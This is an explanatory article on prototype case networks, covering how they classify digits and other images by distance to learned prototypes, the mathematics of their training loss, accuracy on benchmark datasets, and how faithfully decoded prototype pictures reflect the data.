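# Prototype case networks: how they classify, and whether their latent spaces match those of people or other machines

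## What is a prototype case network?

A prototype case network is a neural network that classifies an input by measuring its distance from a small number of learned examples, which people can inspect as pictures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the design in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning Through Prototypes* and tried it first on handwritten digits. To classify one test image, a 6, the network converts it into a list of 40 numbers and measures the distance from that list to each of 15 stored lists. The three nearest, at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, all look like 6s when the network converts them back into pictures. The next nearest, at 0.70, looks like a 0, and the most distant, at 1.69, looks like a 3. The network uses all 15 distances to compute a probability of 99.99% that the image shows a 6.

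The three stored 6s differ in their angle and in where the loop closes, and the test image lies clearly closer to one than to the other two. The nearest stored point therefore shows both the digit and which way of writing a 6 the image resembles.

### Codes, distances and training

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, here the ten digits. Each input is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers. Comparing two grids pixel by pixel works badly. If someone slants a 6 slightly more than usual, many pixels change and the new grid is far from the usual one, though a reader would hardly notice the difference.

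The network makes its comparisons after an encoder has compressed the image. The encoder uses several layers of simple arithmetic to turn the 784 pixel values into a code of 40 numbers. Each code marks a point, much as two numbers mark a point on a map, and the space of all such points is the latent space. To measure how far apart two codes are, the network subtracts one from the other coordinate by coordinate, squares the differences and adds them up. A decoder turns a code back into an image. Together, the encoder and decoder form an autoencoder.

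The network doesn't work at first, because the weights in its encoder and decoder are random numbers. Training changes them in many small steps to lower the training loss, a single number that measures how badly the network performs on examples with known answers. In this design, the loss grows when the network misclassifies an image or reconstructs it poorly, and also when the stored points and the codes of the training images lie far from each other. The same steps also move the stored points, which are the prototypes, so nobody chose the 15 prototypes by hand or decided that three of them should be 6s. Because a prototype lies in the same space as the codes, the decoder can also turn it into an image, called the decoded prototype.

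### What "prototype" means

Li and colleagues warn that the word "prototype" is "overloaded". In their network, a prototype is a point in latent space learned during training. They describe it as very close or identical to one of the training observations, but the loss only encourages this closeness. The decoder turns the prototype into an image, which need not match any image in the data. When they trained the network to recognise the angle of a car, for instance, all the decoded prototypes had the same average colour, because colour does not help to identify the angle.

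Other researchers use "prototype" to mean an actual case that can be looked up in the data. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014) describes a statistical model that sorts data into clusters and picks, for each cluster, the real observation that best represents it and the features that matter there. In a toy example with cartoon faces, the prototype for one cluster is a particular green, square face from the dataset, and only colour and shape matter for that cluster.

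In few-shot learning, where a system must recognise a new class from a handful of labelled examples, a prototype is usually an average. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, give the formula

$$p_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{x_i \in C_k} f(x_i)$$

where $C_k$ is the set of examples of class $k$ and $f$ is the encoder. With five photographs of a rare bird, the prototype is the mean of their five codes. Such a mean can fall in a part of the latent space where no real example lies, and nothing in the method makes it decode to a recognisable picture. It also allows one prototype per class, whereas the digit network ended up with three 6s, three 2s, two 3s and one each of the other seven digits.

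Psychologists use "prototype" in yet another sense. For them, a category prototype is the centre of a category in people's minds, the summary or best example against which they judge its members, so a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Researchers study it by asking people to judge typicality, or how good an example of its category an item is. The loss of a prototype case network doesn't include these judgements, so a prototype that decodes to a well-formed 3 isn't enough reason to think that it sits where people would put the best 3.

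### Explanations built in and explanations added later

People can learn little from the numbers an ordinary neural network computes between its input and its answer. Li and colleagues object that wrong data can enter such a "black box" unnoticed. They cite a prisoner who was denied parole because of an incorrect score from COMPAS, a program that rates offenders' risk.

The common remedy is a post-hoc explanation. Engineers train the network for accuracy, and afterwards someone fits a simpler model to its behaviour or runs a separate procedure to account for its outputs. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, give an example that also involves a 6. A network misclassifies the 6 as a 0. A second program then searches the same training data for the images closest to the 6 by the network's own features, and finds images that look like 6s but are labelled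 0. This is useful to know, and the wrong labels may well have caused the mistake, but the network did not use the retrieved images when it classified the 6. It would give the same answer without the second program, whereas a prototype case network cannot give an answer without its prototypes.

Li and colleagues had two main objections to the post-hoc approach. First, it may be easy to produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of one classification, none of them the real reason. Second, the explaining procedure introduces its own assumptions. Their example is activation maximisation, a search for the input that most strongly excites a chosen part of a network. The raw results tend to be grey and hard to interpret, so researchers add a preference for natural-looking images, and the final picture then reflects that preference as well as the network. *Prototype Based Classification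 from Hierarchy to Fairness* (Tucker and Shah, 2022) later added that explanations decoupled from a model's logic can mislead and may be open to deliberate manipulation.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the network computed. A prototype case network's explanation of how it gets from distances to a class can reasonably be called faithful, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic. But before that step, the encoder turns 784 pixels into 40 numbers, which is as hard to follow as in any other network. Li and colleagues say only that their model lets people "partially trace the path of classification". On digits, the model was only slightly less accurate than a conventional network of similar design, classifying 99.22% of test images correctly compared with 99.23%.

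Le and colleagues are more sceptical about prototypes in general. They think that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model easier to interpret than a plain linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. They think interpretability depends on how designers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real data and check them. Of the 101 papers they analysed most closely, 26 offer explicit explanations by cases or parts, but only four test whether those explanations are faithful.

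### Where the design came from

Case-based reasoning, the older tradition in the paper's title, is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving the most similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions. Kim and colleagues trace its inspiration to studies of human decision-making, and mention field studies of the fire service, where experienced officers match a new situation to a typical one they already know how to handle. Advocates consider the method naturally transparent because people reason this way at least some of the time. But in the literature Keane and Kenny reviewed on pairing neural networks with case-based systems, they found fewer than five papers that adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

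The learned reference points come from a separate line of work, vector quantisation, which replaces a large set of data points with a short codebook of representative ones. In learning vector quantisation, developed by the Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen, each codebook vector has a class label, training moves the vectors, and a new input takes the label of the nearest one. This is close to the digit example, but without the encoder. Kohonen's basic method measures distance in the original input space, whereas the 2018 network learns the space in which it measures distance. Li and colleagues attribute the network's good performance mainly to learning that space.

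The Bayesian Case Model contributed the idea of using prototypes to explain things to people, and some evidence that they help. In a task that required understanding the clusters in a dataset, participants who saw its prototypes did better than those who saw the output of a standard clustering method. Cynthia Rudin co-authored both this model and the 2018 network.

ProtoPNet, introduced in 2019, compares patches of an image with prototypes of parts, such as a bird's beak, whereas the 2018 network compares whole images. In their survey *This looks like what?* (2025), Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues treat ProtoPNet as the start of a separate line, the part-prototype networks. They found 53 papers on these networks in leading venues up to 2025. Prototype methods of all kinds have also spread in medicine. Le and colleagues counted 42 medical-imaging studies in 2023 and 129 in 2025, although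 many of these use prototypes to learn from fewer labelled scans rather than to explain results.

The name "prototype case network", abbreviated PCN, appears in *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2022) and in Tucker and Shah's paper of the same year, but not in the 2018 paper that introduced the design. Julie Shah, an author of both 2022 papers, had worked with Rudin on the Bayesian Case Model. The survey by Le and colleagues lists what appears to be the same network as "PrototypeDNN", so a reader who searches under only one name will miss part of the literature.

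### Whose representation?

Unlike the network's inventors, Tucker and colleagues were interested in it as a way to build machines that could work in a team with people or other machines. They argued that good teammates represent a situation in similar ways. For example, if a firefighter asks a local for directions and the local sketches a floor plan on a napkin, the sketch helps only if both take the same side of it to be north. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same inputs in similar ways. In the 2018 results, the network's codes for the digits had formed clusters around prototypical digits, so Tucker and colleagues thought it plausible that the network's design and training loss were enough to match people's representations. They doubted that its latent space would match those of other machines.

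This raises the questions of whether the clusters and similarities in such a network match those people use, and whether two machines that classify equally well represent their inputs in the same way.

The clusters are weak evidence that the network's latent space matches a person's. People supplied the digit labels, and the loss is lower when codes lie near prototypes, so clusters by digit would tend to form whether or not the rest of the arrangement resembled anything in a human mind. People also don't have a single arrangement to match. They would sort the same images into ten groups to identify the digits, but into two if they cared only whether each digit was odd or even.

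A network can be perfectly readable to people and still have a code that no other system shares. In a latent space with two coordinates, drawn as a map, the 6s might lie in the north and the 0s in the east. Rotating the whole map a quarter turn clockwise, prototypes included, and adjusting the encoder and decoder to match would leave all the distances, classifications and decoded prototypes unchanged. A person could read the second network as well as the first. But the 6s would now lie in the east, so the second network would classify the first network's code for a 0 as a 6. Something like this happens in practice. When Tucker and colleagues trained a prototype case network to tell odd digits from even ones, it formed the two clusters, "but at surprising orientations".

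*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compares such choices to the side of the road on which a country drives. Left and right work equally well as long as everyone agrees, but a driver who has only practised alone cannot know which side the others use. In one of the paper's experiments, the convention is the representation itself, and a new autoencoder has to learn the code of an existing one. The loss function of a prototype case network has no term for agreement with the code of another person or machine.

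People are in a similar position, even though they can look at the pictures. The network placed the 6 from the opening example closer to its 0 (a distance of 0.70) than to its 5 (0.88). A person can check these distances, use them to reach the right answer, and still think the 6 looks more like the 5.

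## How does it turn distances into a class?

A prototype case network combines the distances into one score per class, then converts the scores into probabilities. The encoder does hundreds of thousands of multiplications to encode a single digit, but the rest is simple enough to do by hand.

### From an image to a probability

The encoder $f$ turns the pixel values $\mathbf{x}$ of an image into a code $\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{x})$, a list of $q$ numbers. The digit network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* uses $q = 40$. Its four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, shrink the grid from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14, 7 by 7, 4 by 4 and 2 by 2. The last layer has ten filters, which gives 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 numbers. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. All codes therefore lie inside a 40-dimensional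 cube with sides of length 1, and Li and colleagues could start training with the prototypes at random points in that cube.

The next layer holds $m$ prototypes, $\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_m$, each of them also a list of $q$ numbers. For each prototype it computes the squared distance to the code:

$$d_j = \|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{q} (z_i - p_{ji})^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th number in the code, and $p_{ji}$ is the $i$-th number in prototype $j$. The double bars mean the length of a vector.

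A weight matrix $W$ then combines the distances. It has one row for each of the $K$ classes and one column for each prototype, so the entry $W_{kj}$ sets how much the distance to prototype $j$ counts for class $k$. The score of class $k$ is

$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\, d_j$$

Finally, the softmax function turns the $K$ scores into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{v_l}}$$

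The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

The network learns $W$ during training. Because a large distance means a poor match, a prototype usually gets a strongly negative weight for the class it looks like. In the digit network, the weight from the 0 prototype to the class 0 is −25.66. The 6 from the opening example lay at a distance of 0.70 from that prototype, which took about 18 off the score for 0. The three prototypes that look like a 6 have weights of about −11 for the class 6. They lay at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, so together they took only about 9 off the score for 6. The network thus works largely by ruling out classes whose prototypes are far from the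 input. Each prototype also has smaller weights for the other classes, which make the explanations harder to read.

### A small example

In the simplest version, each class has one prototype and $W$ is minus the identity matrix, with −1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The score of a class is then minus the squared distance to its prototype, so the network always picks the class with the nearest prototype.

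Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the three prototypes lie at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the encoder outputs the code (0.5, 0.2).

| Prototype | Squared distance $d$ | $e^{-d}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 | 0.748 | 0.85 |
| (2, 0) | 1.5² + 0.2² = 2.29 | 0.101 | 0.12 |
| (0, 2) | 0.5² + 1.8² = 3.49 | 0.031 | 0.03 |

The exponentials add up to 0.880, and dividing each of them by this total gives the probabilities.

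The result depends on the scale of the latent space as well as its layout. Halving every coordinate would reduce the squared distances to a quarter and lower the probability of the first class from 0.85 to 0.49. A learned $W$ can compensate with larger weights, as it does in the digit network. That network's distances for the 6 ran only from 0.15 to 1.69, so with weights of −1 no class could have been more than about five times as probable as another. The network reached 99.99% because its weights were ten or twenty times larger.

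### What the training loss does to the latent space

Training lowers a loss with four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

The three λs are numbers that the designers choose to balance the terms. Li and colleagues set all three to 0.05 for the digits. With $n$ training images $\mathbf{x}_i$, their correct classes $y_i$ and the decoder $g$, the terms are

$$E = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid \mathbf{x}_i) \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|g(f(\mathbf{x}_i)) - \mathbf{x}_i\|^2$$

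$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i} \|\mathbf{p}_j - f(\mathbf{x}_i)\|^2 \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \|f(\mathbf{x}_i) - \mathbf{p}_j\|^2$$

$E$, the cross-entropy, measures classification error and is the only term that uses the labels. In the small example, it would be 0.16 if the first class were correct and 3.36 if the third were. Lowering $E$ moves codes towards the prototypes of the right class and away from those of wrong classes.

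$R$ measures how badly the decoder redraws the images from their codes. To keep $R$ low, the encoder has to preserve details that the classification doesn't need, such as the slant of a 6. If all the 6s had the same code, the decoder would draw them all the same way.

$R_1$ measures the distance from each prototype to its nearest training code, which pulls the prototypes towards the data. $R_2$ measures the distance from each training code to its nearest prototype, which gathers the codes into clusters.

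Each of the two terms penalizes a fault that the other does not. If the training codes in the small example are (0.5, 0.2), (0.1, 0) and (2, 0.3), every code has a prototype close by, so $R_2$ is only 0.13. But the squared distance from the prototype at (0, 2) to its nearest code is 3.49, which raises $R_1$ to 1.20. If all three prototypes move to (0.5, 0.2), $R_1$ drops to zero, because each prototype coincides with a training code. $R_2$ rises to 0.82, mainly because no prototype is left near (2, 0.3). In the car experiment, leaving out either term spoiled the set of decoded prototypes.

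$R_2$ also conflicts with $R$. $R_2$ would be lowest if every code lay exactly on a prototype, but the decoder would then receive only 15 different codes and could draw only 15 different images of digits. With both terms in the loss, training tends to produce tight clusters that still have some width.

The minimum in $R_1$ runs over the whole training set. Computing it at every training step would take too long, so Li and colleagues searched only the current minibatch, the random sample of images used in that step. The nearest code in a sample can't be nearer than the nearest code in the full set, so this shortcut tends to overstate $R_1$. The error hardly matters for digits, because a minibatch of 250 images contains about 25 of each, but it could matter for rare classes. If a class made up 1% of the images, about one minibatch in twelve would contain none of them, and $R_1$ would then pull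 that class's prototype towards the codes of other classes.

Li and colleagues trained the network for 1,500 passes through the data. They distorted the images slightly at random, so that the network saw a different version of each digit on each pass.

An experiment in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the network can succeed without finding good places for its prototypes. The researchers placed the prototypes at random, froze them, and trained only the autoencoder and the classification weights. The network was about as accurate on digits as one with prototypes taken from an already trained network, and its decoded prototypes were just as sharp. Apparently, the encoder can arrange the codes around the prototypes wherever they are. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that the prototypes lie at natural centres in the data.

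### When the classifier is linear

Ordinary neural networks usually end in a linear layer. It gives class $k$ the score $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{z} + b_k$, where the dot means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, $\mathbf{w}_k$ is a list of learned weights and $b_k$ is a learned constant called the bias. Scores based on squared distances look different, but with one prototype per class and $W$ equal to minus the identity they amount to the same thing. Multiplying out the square gives

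$$-\|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_k\|^2 = -\|\mathbf{z}\|^2 + 2\,\mathbf{p}_k \cdot \mathbf{z} - \|\mathbf{p}_k\|^2$$

The term $-\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$ is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms form a linear layer with weights $2\mathbf{p}_k$ and bias $-\|\mathbf{p}_k\|^2$. In the small example, the remaining scores are 0, −2 and −3.2, which again give probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. The boundaries between classes are straight, and the one between the first two classes is the vertical line halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 0).

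The only apparent restriction is that the prototype fixes the bias as well as the weights, but this usually doesn't limit the classifier. Adding the same vector to all the $\mathbf{w}_k$ of an ordinary linear layer changes every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. If there are at most $q + 1$ classes, and the weight vectors don't line up in some special way, one can always choose the added vector so that the biases take the required form. Almost any linear layer for ten digits and a 40-number code is therefore equivalent to a nearest-prototype classifier, though its "prototypes" could lie anywhere in the latent space and might decode to noise. In this simplest version, then, the prototype case network chooses a class in almost the same way as an ordinary network. It differs mainly in its reconstruction and clustering terms, which keep the prototypes near the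 data.

Many recent systems give all codes and prototypes a length of 1. The squared distance is then $2 - 2\,\mathbf{p}_k \cdot \mathbf{z}$ (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026, *OPAL*), so the nearest prototype is the one whose direction is most similar to the code's.

With a learned $W$, the score of class $k$ becomes

$$v_k = s_k \|\mathbf{z}\|^2 - 2\Big(\sum_{j} W_{kj}\,\mathbf{p}_j\Big) \cdot \mathbf{z} + \sum_{j} W_{kj}\|\mathbf{p}_j\|^2, \qquad s_k = \sum_{j} W_{kj}$$

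The squared length of the code is now multiplied by $s_k$, the sum of row $k$ of $W$. This term cancels only if all the rows have the same sum, which the loss does not require. In the digit network, the published weights add up to about −8.3 for class 0 and +0.2 for class 8. That network is therefore not linear in its latent space, and the boundary between two classes with unequal sums is part of a sphere.

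If the first class's weight in the example is −2 instead of −1, the boundary between the first two classes becomes an arc of a circle centered at (−2, 0). A code at (0.9, 0) is closer to the first prototype, with a squared distance of 0.81 to the first and 1.21 to the second. But its score is −1.62 for the first class and −1.21 for the second, so the network assigns it to the second class.

### Which part of the code counts

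Tucker and Shah removed the matrix $W$. Their version applies the softmax directly to the negative squared distances, which gives one probability per prototype. If a class has several prototypes, the network adds their probabilities. They noticed that part of every code doesn't affect the output of such a network.

Imagine a flat sheet that passes through all the prototypes. With three prototypes it is a plane, and with $m$ prototypes it has at most $m - 1$ dimensions. Any code $\mathbf{z}$ has a closest point on the sheet, its projection $\mathbf{z}_{\text{proj}}$. The remainder, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{orth}} = \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}_{\text{proj}}$, is at right angles to the sheet. The step from the projection to any prototype lies within the sheet, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

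$$\|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j\|^2 = \|\mathbf{z}_{\text{proj}} - \mathbf{p}_j\|^2 + \|\mathbf{z}_{\text{orth}}\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every prototype, so the softmax cancels it. Suppose the small example had a third dimension, with the prototypes at height 0 and the code at height 5. The squared distances would rise to 25.29, 27.29 and 28.49, but the probabilities would still be 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03.

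The ignored part of the code can be large. For one of their digit networks, Tucker and Shah used 20 prototypes and the same encoder design as in 2018. Twenty points span at most 19 dimensions, so at least 21 of the code's 40 dimensions had no influence on the class. The decoder still receives the whole code, so the encoder could use the spare dimensions to store, say, stroke thickness without affecting the classification. Tucker and Shah also changed the training loss to apply its clustering terms only to the projected codes, so that codes gather around prototypes within the sheet but can spread out in other directions.

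The result doesn't fully hold for the 2018 network. With a learned $W$, each class's score includes the squared length of $\mathbf{z}_{\text{orth}}$ multiplied by $s_k$, and this term cancels only under the same condition of equal row sums. But the digit network's 15 prototypes span at most 14 dimensions, and the other 26 or more can affect the class only through this one length.

The distinction can matter a lot in a much larger system, such as the vision model DINOv3 7B. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, took the model's codes for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the average code of each class, scaled to length 1, as its prototype and scored each image by its dot product with each prototype. This classified 85.5% of the images correctly. Then they rotated the images'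 deviations from their class average in a random direction for each class. The classes stayed as spread out as before and their averages didn't move, but accuracy rose to 100%. In a space with so many dimensions, a random rotation sends nearly all of the deviation into directions that don't point towards any prototype. All the original errors had come from the small part of the variation that pointed towards prototypes.

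### Accuracy in 2018

The conventional network, which scored 99.23% to the digit network's 99.22%, had neither a decoder nor a prototype layer. Li and colleagues also trained a version that kept the decoder but replaced the prototype layer with an ordinary layer of the same size. It scored 99.24%, so the three networks differ by only one or two images out of 10,000.

The second test used computer-drawn cars seen from 11 angles, with the angle as the class. The network had 11 prototypes and classified 93.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.2% for a version without the decoder and prototype layer. There were only 154 test images, so the difference is one image. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the network scored 89.95%. For comparison, Li and colleagues cited results of 87.6% to 92.5% for networks of similar complexity, rather than training an ordinary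 network themselves.

These tests were too easy or too small to reveal a modest loss of accuracy. Tucker and Shah later matched the 99.22% on digits without $W$, then tried CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. With a ResNet-18 encoder already trained on ImageNet and one prototype per class, they reached 76%, the standard result for ordinary networks with that encoder.

### Accuracy on harder data

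The recent networks most similar to the 2018 network also have a decoder and whole-image prototypes, but use a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a distribution of possible codes instead of a single point. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) gives each class several prototypes and compares the resulting network with an ordinary one that has the same encoder. *ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026) keeps the encoder design but doesn't assign prototypes to classes in advance. It also replaces the distance to each prototype with the probability that the image belongs to the cluster around that prototype. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, QuickDraw contains sketches, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes.

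| Dataset | Ordinary network | ProtoVAE | ProtoGMVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| QuickDraw | 86.7 | 87.5 | not tested |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 92.2 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 82.0 |

ProtoVAE matches or slightly beats the ordinary network throughout. ProtoGMVAE is about two points behind the ordinary network on the two sets of photographs, although the ordinary network's figures come from the earlier paper. Blanchard and colleagues accept this loss because their prototypes represent the data better. They think the loss occurs because their latent space places images that look alike close together, which makes similar-looking classes harder to separate.

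Adding more prototype layers hasn't improved accuracy. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* describes a network based directly on the 2018 design, but with four prototype layers in a row. It scored 98.05% on MNIST, more than a percentage point below the original.

The encoder affects accuracy much more than any of this. The ordinary network in the table has only a few layers, and its 83.9% on CIFAR-10 is low by current standards. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

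They also tested prototypes at a larger scale. These networks have no decoder. They learn one prototype per class, set all codes and prototypes to length 1, and compare their directions. On ImageNet-1K, three such networks scored between 76.4% and 76.7%, compared with 75.4% for the same encoder with an ordinary final layer. On CIFAR-100, the best reached 73.6%, compared with 72.1%. In another experiment, they trained an encoder to give images of the same class similar codes, then used the average code of each class as its prototype. This scored 75.1% on ImageNet-1K, the same as a linear layer trained on top of that encoder, and avoided the hours of computing usually needed to train such a layer.

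Class averages can also serve as prototypes for an encoder that is no longer being trained. Avidan and colleagues used such encoders for images, text and sound, and report that this kind of classifier closely tracks a trained linear layer. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A softmax over negative distances to the class averages was right 85.4% of the time across 49 datasets, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

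Some recent part-prototype networks also perform about as well as ordinary ones, or better. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) reports performance comparable to that of standard networks on climate data and satellite images. Carretero and colleagues fix the prototypes before training and let only the encoder learn. Their networks are better than ordinary ones with the same encoders at telling apart closely related classes, such as bird species, car models and dog breeds.

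Comparing codes with prototypes therefore usually loses little accuracy, and sometimes none, which is unsurprising given the linear result. But the whole-image classifiers that were competitive on ImageNet had no decoder, so their prototypes did not have to be drawable. Those with a decoder were competitive on small images, mostly with small encoders. It remains an open question how much accuracy a network would lose if it had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and have a recognisable picture for every prototype.

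## How is a prototype turned into a picture?

The decoder can easily turn a prototype into a picture, because it handles a prototype like any other code. It is harder to judge how closely the picture resembles the real images near the prototype, and how much of its content affects the classification.

### Running the decoder

Li and colleagues draw each of the digit network's prototypes by arranging its 40 numbers into ten 2 by 2 grids, the shape of the encoder's output, and running the decoder on them. The decoder's four layers mirror the encoder's and enlarge the grids to 4 by 4, 7 by 7, 14 by 14 and then 28 by 28, the size of a digit image. Each layer uses a learned filter to spread every number over a small neighbourhood, and adds the values where neighbourhoods overlap. A sigmoid at the end keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

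The decoder learns its own filters rather than running the encoder backwards. It learns them from the reconstruction term $R$, which compares training images with the pictures the decoder produces from their codes. No term in the loss uses the picture of a prototype. If that picture resembles a digit, it is because the prototype lies close to codes that the decoder has learned to turn into pictures.

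### How far the picture can be from a real image

Li and colleagues argue that a continuous decoder should turn two very close codes into similar images. A slightly stronger assumption puts a number on this. Let $C$ be the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the most that the output image can change per unit of distance moved in latent space. For a prototype $\mathbf{p}$ and any training image $\mathbf{x}$, the triangle inequality gives

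$$\|g(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{x}\| \le \|g(\mathbf{p}) - g(f(\mathbf{x}))\| + \|g(f(\mathbf{x})) - \mathbf{x}\| \le C\,\|\mathbf{p} - f(\mathbf{x})\| + \|g(f(\mathbf{x})) - \mathbf{x}\|$$

The decoded prototype can therefore differ from the training image by at most $C$ times the distance between the prototype and the image's code in latent space, plus the autoencoder's error on that image. (These distances are not squared.) Training lowers the first term through $R_1$, which pulls each prototype towards its nearest training code, and the second through $R$.

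On the digits, the average squared reconstruction error, summed over 784 pixels, was 4.22, so a pixel was typically off by about 7% of the range from black to white. For an image with exactly this error, the second part of the bound is √4.22, or 2.05. If $C$ is 10 and the prototype lies 0.1 from the image's code, the bound is 3.05, or about 11% per pixel, and the picture must look much like the training image. If the prototype lies 1 away instead, the bound rises to 12.05, or 43% per pixel, and the picture could look like almost anything.

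Li and colleagues took the low reconstruction error as assurance that the decoder maps prototypes faithfully to images, but the error concerns only the second part of the bound. The first part depends on $C$ and on where the prototypes ended up. A decoder made of weighted sums and sigmoids always has a finite $C$, but nothing in the loss keeps it small.

Even a tight bound applies to a single point, but the classifier responds to a region of inputs around it. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prototype that looks like a blue jay. The prototype might stand for the blue colour, the bird's outline or the texture of its feathers, and one picture can't show which.

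Their own network, ProtoFlow, removes the second part of the bound. Its encoder is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps, so the decoder is the encoder's exact inverse. Each prototype is a Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points around a centre, and people can look at pictures of many points in it.

A prototype's centre and the rest of its cloud can decode to very different pictures. Carmichael and colleagues trained two versions on CIFAR-10, one with a penalty for classifying two altered copies of the same image differently. With the penalty, the centres decoded to good-looking pictures, but samples from the clouds decoded to noise. Without it, the centres decoded to blurry, uninformative pictures, while the samples looked like members of their class. The training images' codes also lay much closer to the centres without the penalty. A clear picture of a prototype is therefore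 weak evidence that the region around it holds similar images, and a blurry picture doesn't rule this out.

### Why decoded prototypes look averaged

Squared error favours averages. Suppose that the encoder gives $n$ different images the same code. The decoder can draw only one picture $\mathbf{a}$ for all of them, and the total error is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{a}\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbf{a} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{x}_i$, the pixel-by-pixel mean. If a pixel is white in half of the images and black in the other half, grey gives an average squared error of 0.25 per image, compared with 0.5 for either black or white. The picture with the lowest error therefore matches none of the images. Images seldom share exactly the same code, but a smooth decoder has to make a similar compromise between images whose codes are nearly the same.

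$R_2$ adds a second kind of averaging by pulling a prototype towards the mean of the codes around it. The decoder may then draw something intermediate, even if it can draw each of the original images sharply.

Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl (2024) almost isolate this second effect in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*. They first trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits without using the labels, then placed prototypes in its latent space with a form of learning vector quantisation. One task was to tell 0s and 1s, grouped as a single class, from 2s and 3s. With one prototype per class, each decoded prototype looked like two overlaid digits. With two per class, the four digits appeared separately, although the labels didn't distinguish a 0 from a 1. Accuracy rose only from 91.5% to 92.9%, so the prototypes that didn't look like any digit had classified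 nearly as well.

Averaging may also explain why the car network's prototypes are all the same colour. The training set shows each of 169 cars from all 11 angles, so every class contains the same mixture of colours, and averaging within each class gives the same colour. Li and colleagues' explanation, that colour doesn't matter for the angle, is plausible, but the prototypes would probably share a colour even if the classifier did respond to colour. To find out whether the classifier does, one would have to repaint a car and see whether the class probabilities change.

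The same caution applies to the network's prototypes for the clothing in Fashion-MNIST, which lack stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the outline matters more for the classification. But averaging could also explain it, because fine details vary from one shirt to the next and so disappear first.

### Removing the terms that hold prototypes near the data

Li and colleagues used the cars to test how $R_1$ and $R_2$ affect the pictures. With both terms in the loss, the 11 decoded prototypes were recognisable cars. When both were removed, the prototypes no longer looked like real images, and removing $R_1$ alone had much the same effect. Removing $R_2$ alone left realistic cars, but some of them resembled each other, and together they did not represent the whole dataset.

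The bound explains most of this. Without $R_1$, a prototype can drift to a part of the latent space with no training codes, like the prototype at (0, 2) in the small example. The classifier can still use the distance to such a point, but the decoder hasn't learned to turn points there into pictures. Without $R_2$, several prototypes can settle near the same code.

Readers have to judge the test by eye, from a few sets of pictures from one small dataset. The test also doesn't prove that the prototypes themselves have to move, since the 2025 network with frozen random prototypes produced equally sharp pictures.

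### Detail that the classifier ignores

A decoded prototype can also include details that don't affect the classification, because the decoder uses the whole code, including the part that Tucker and Shah found had no effect on the class in their version without $W$.

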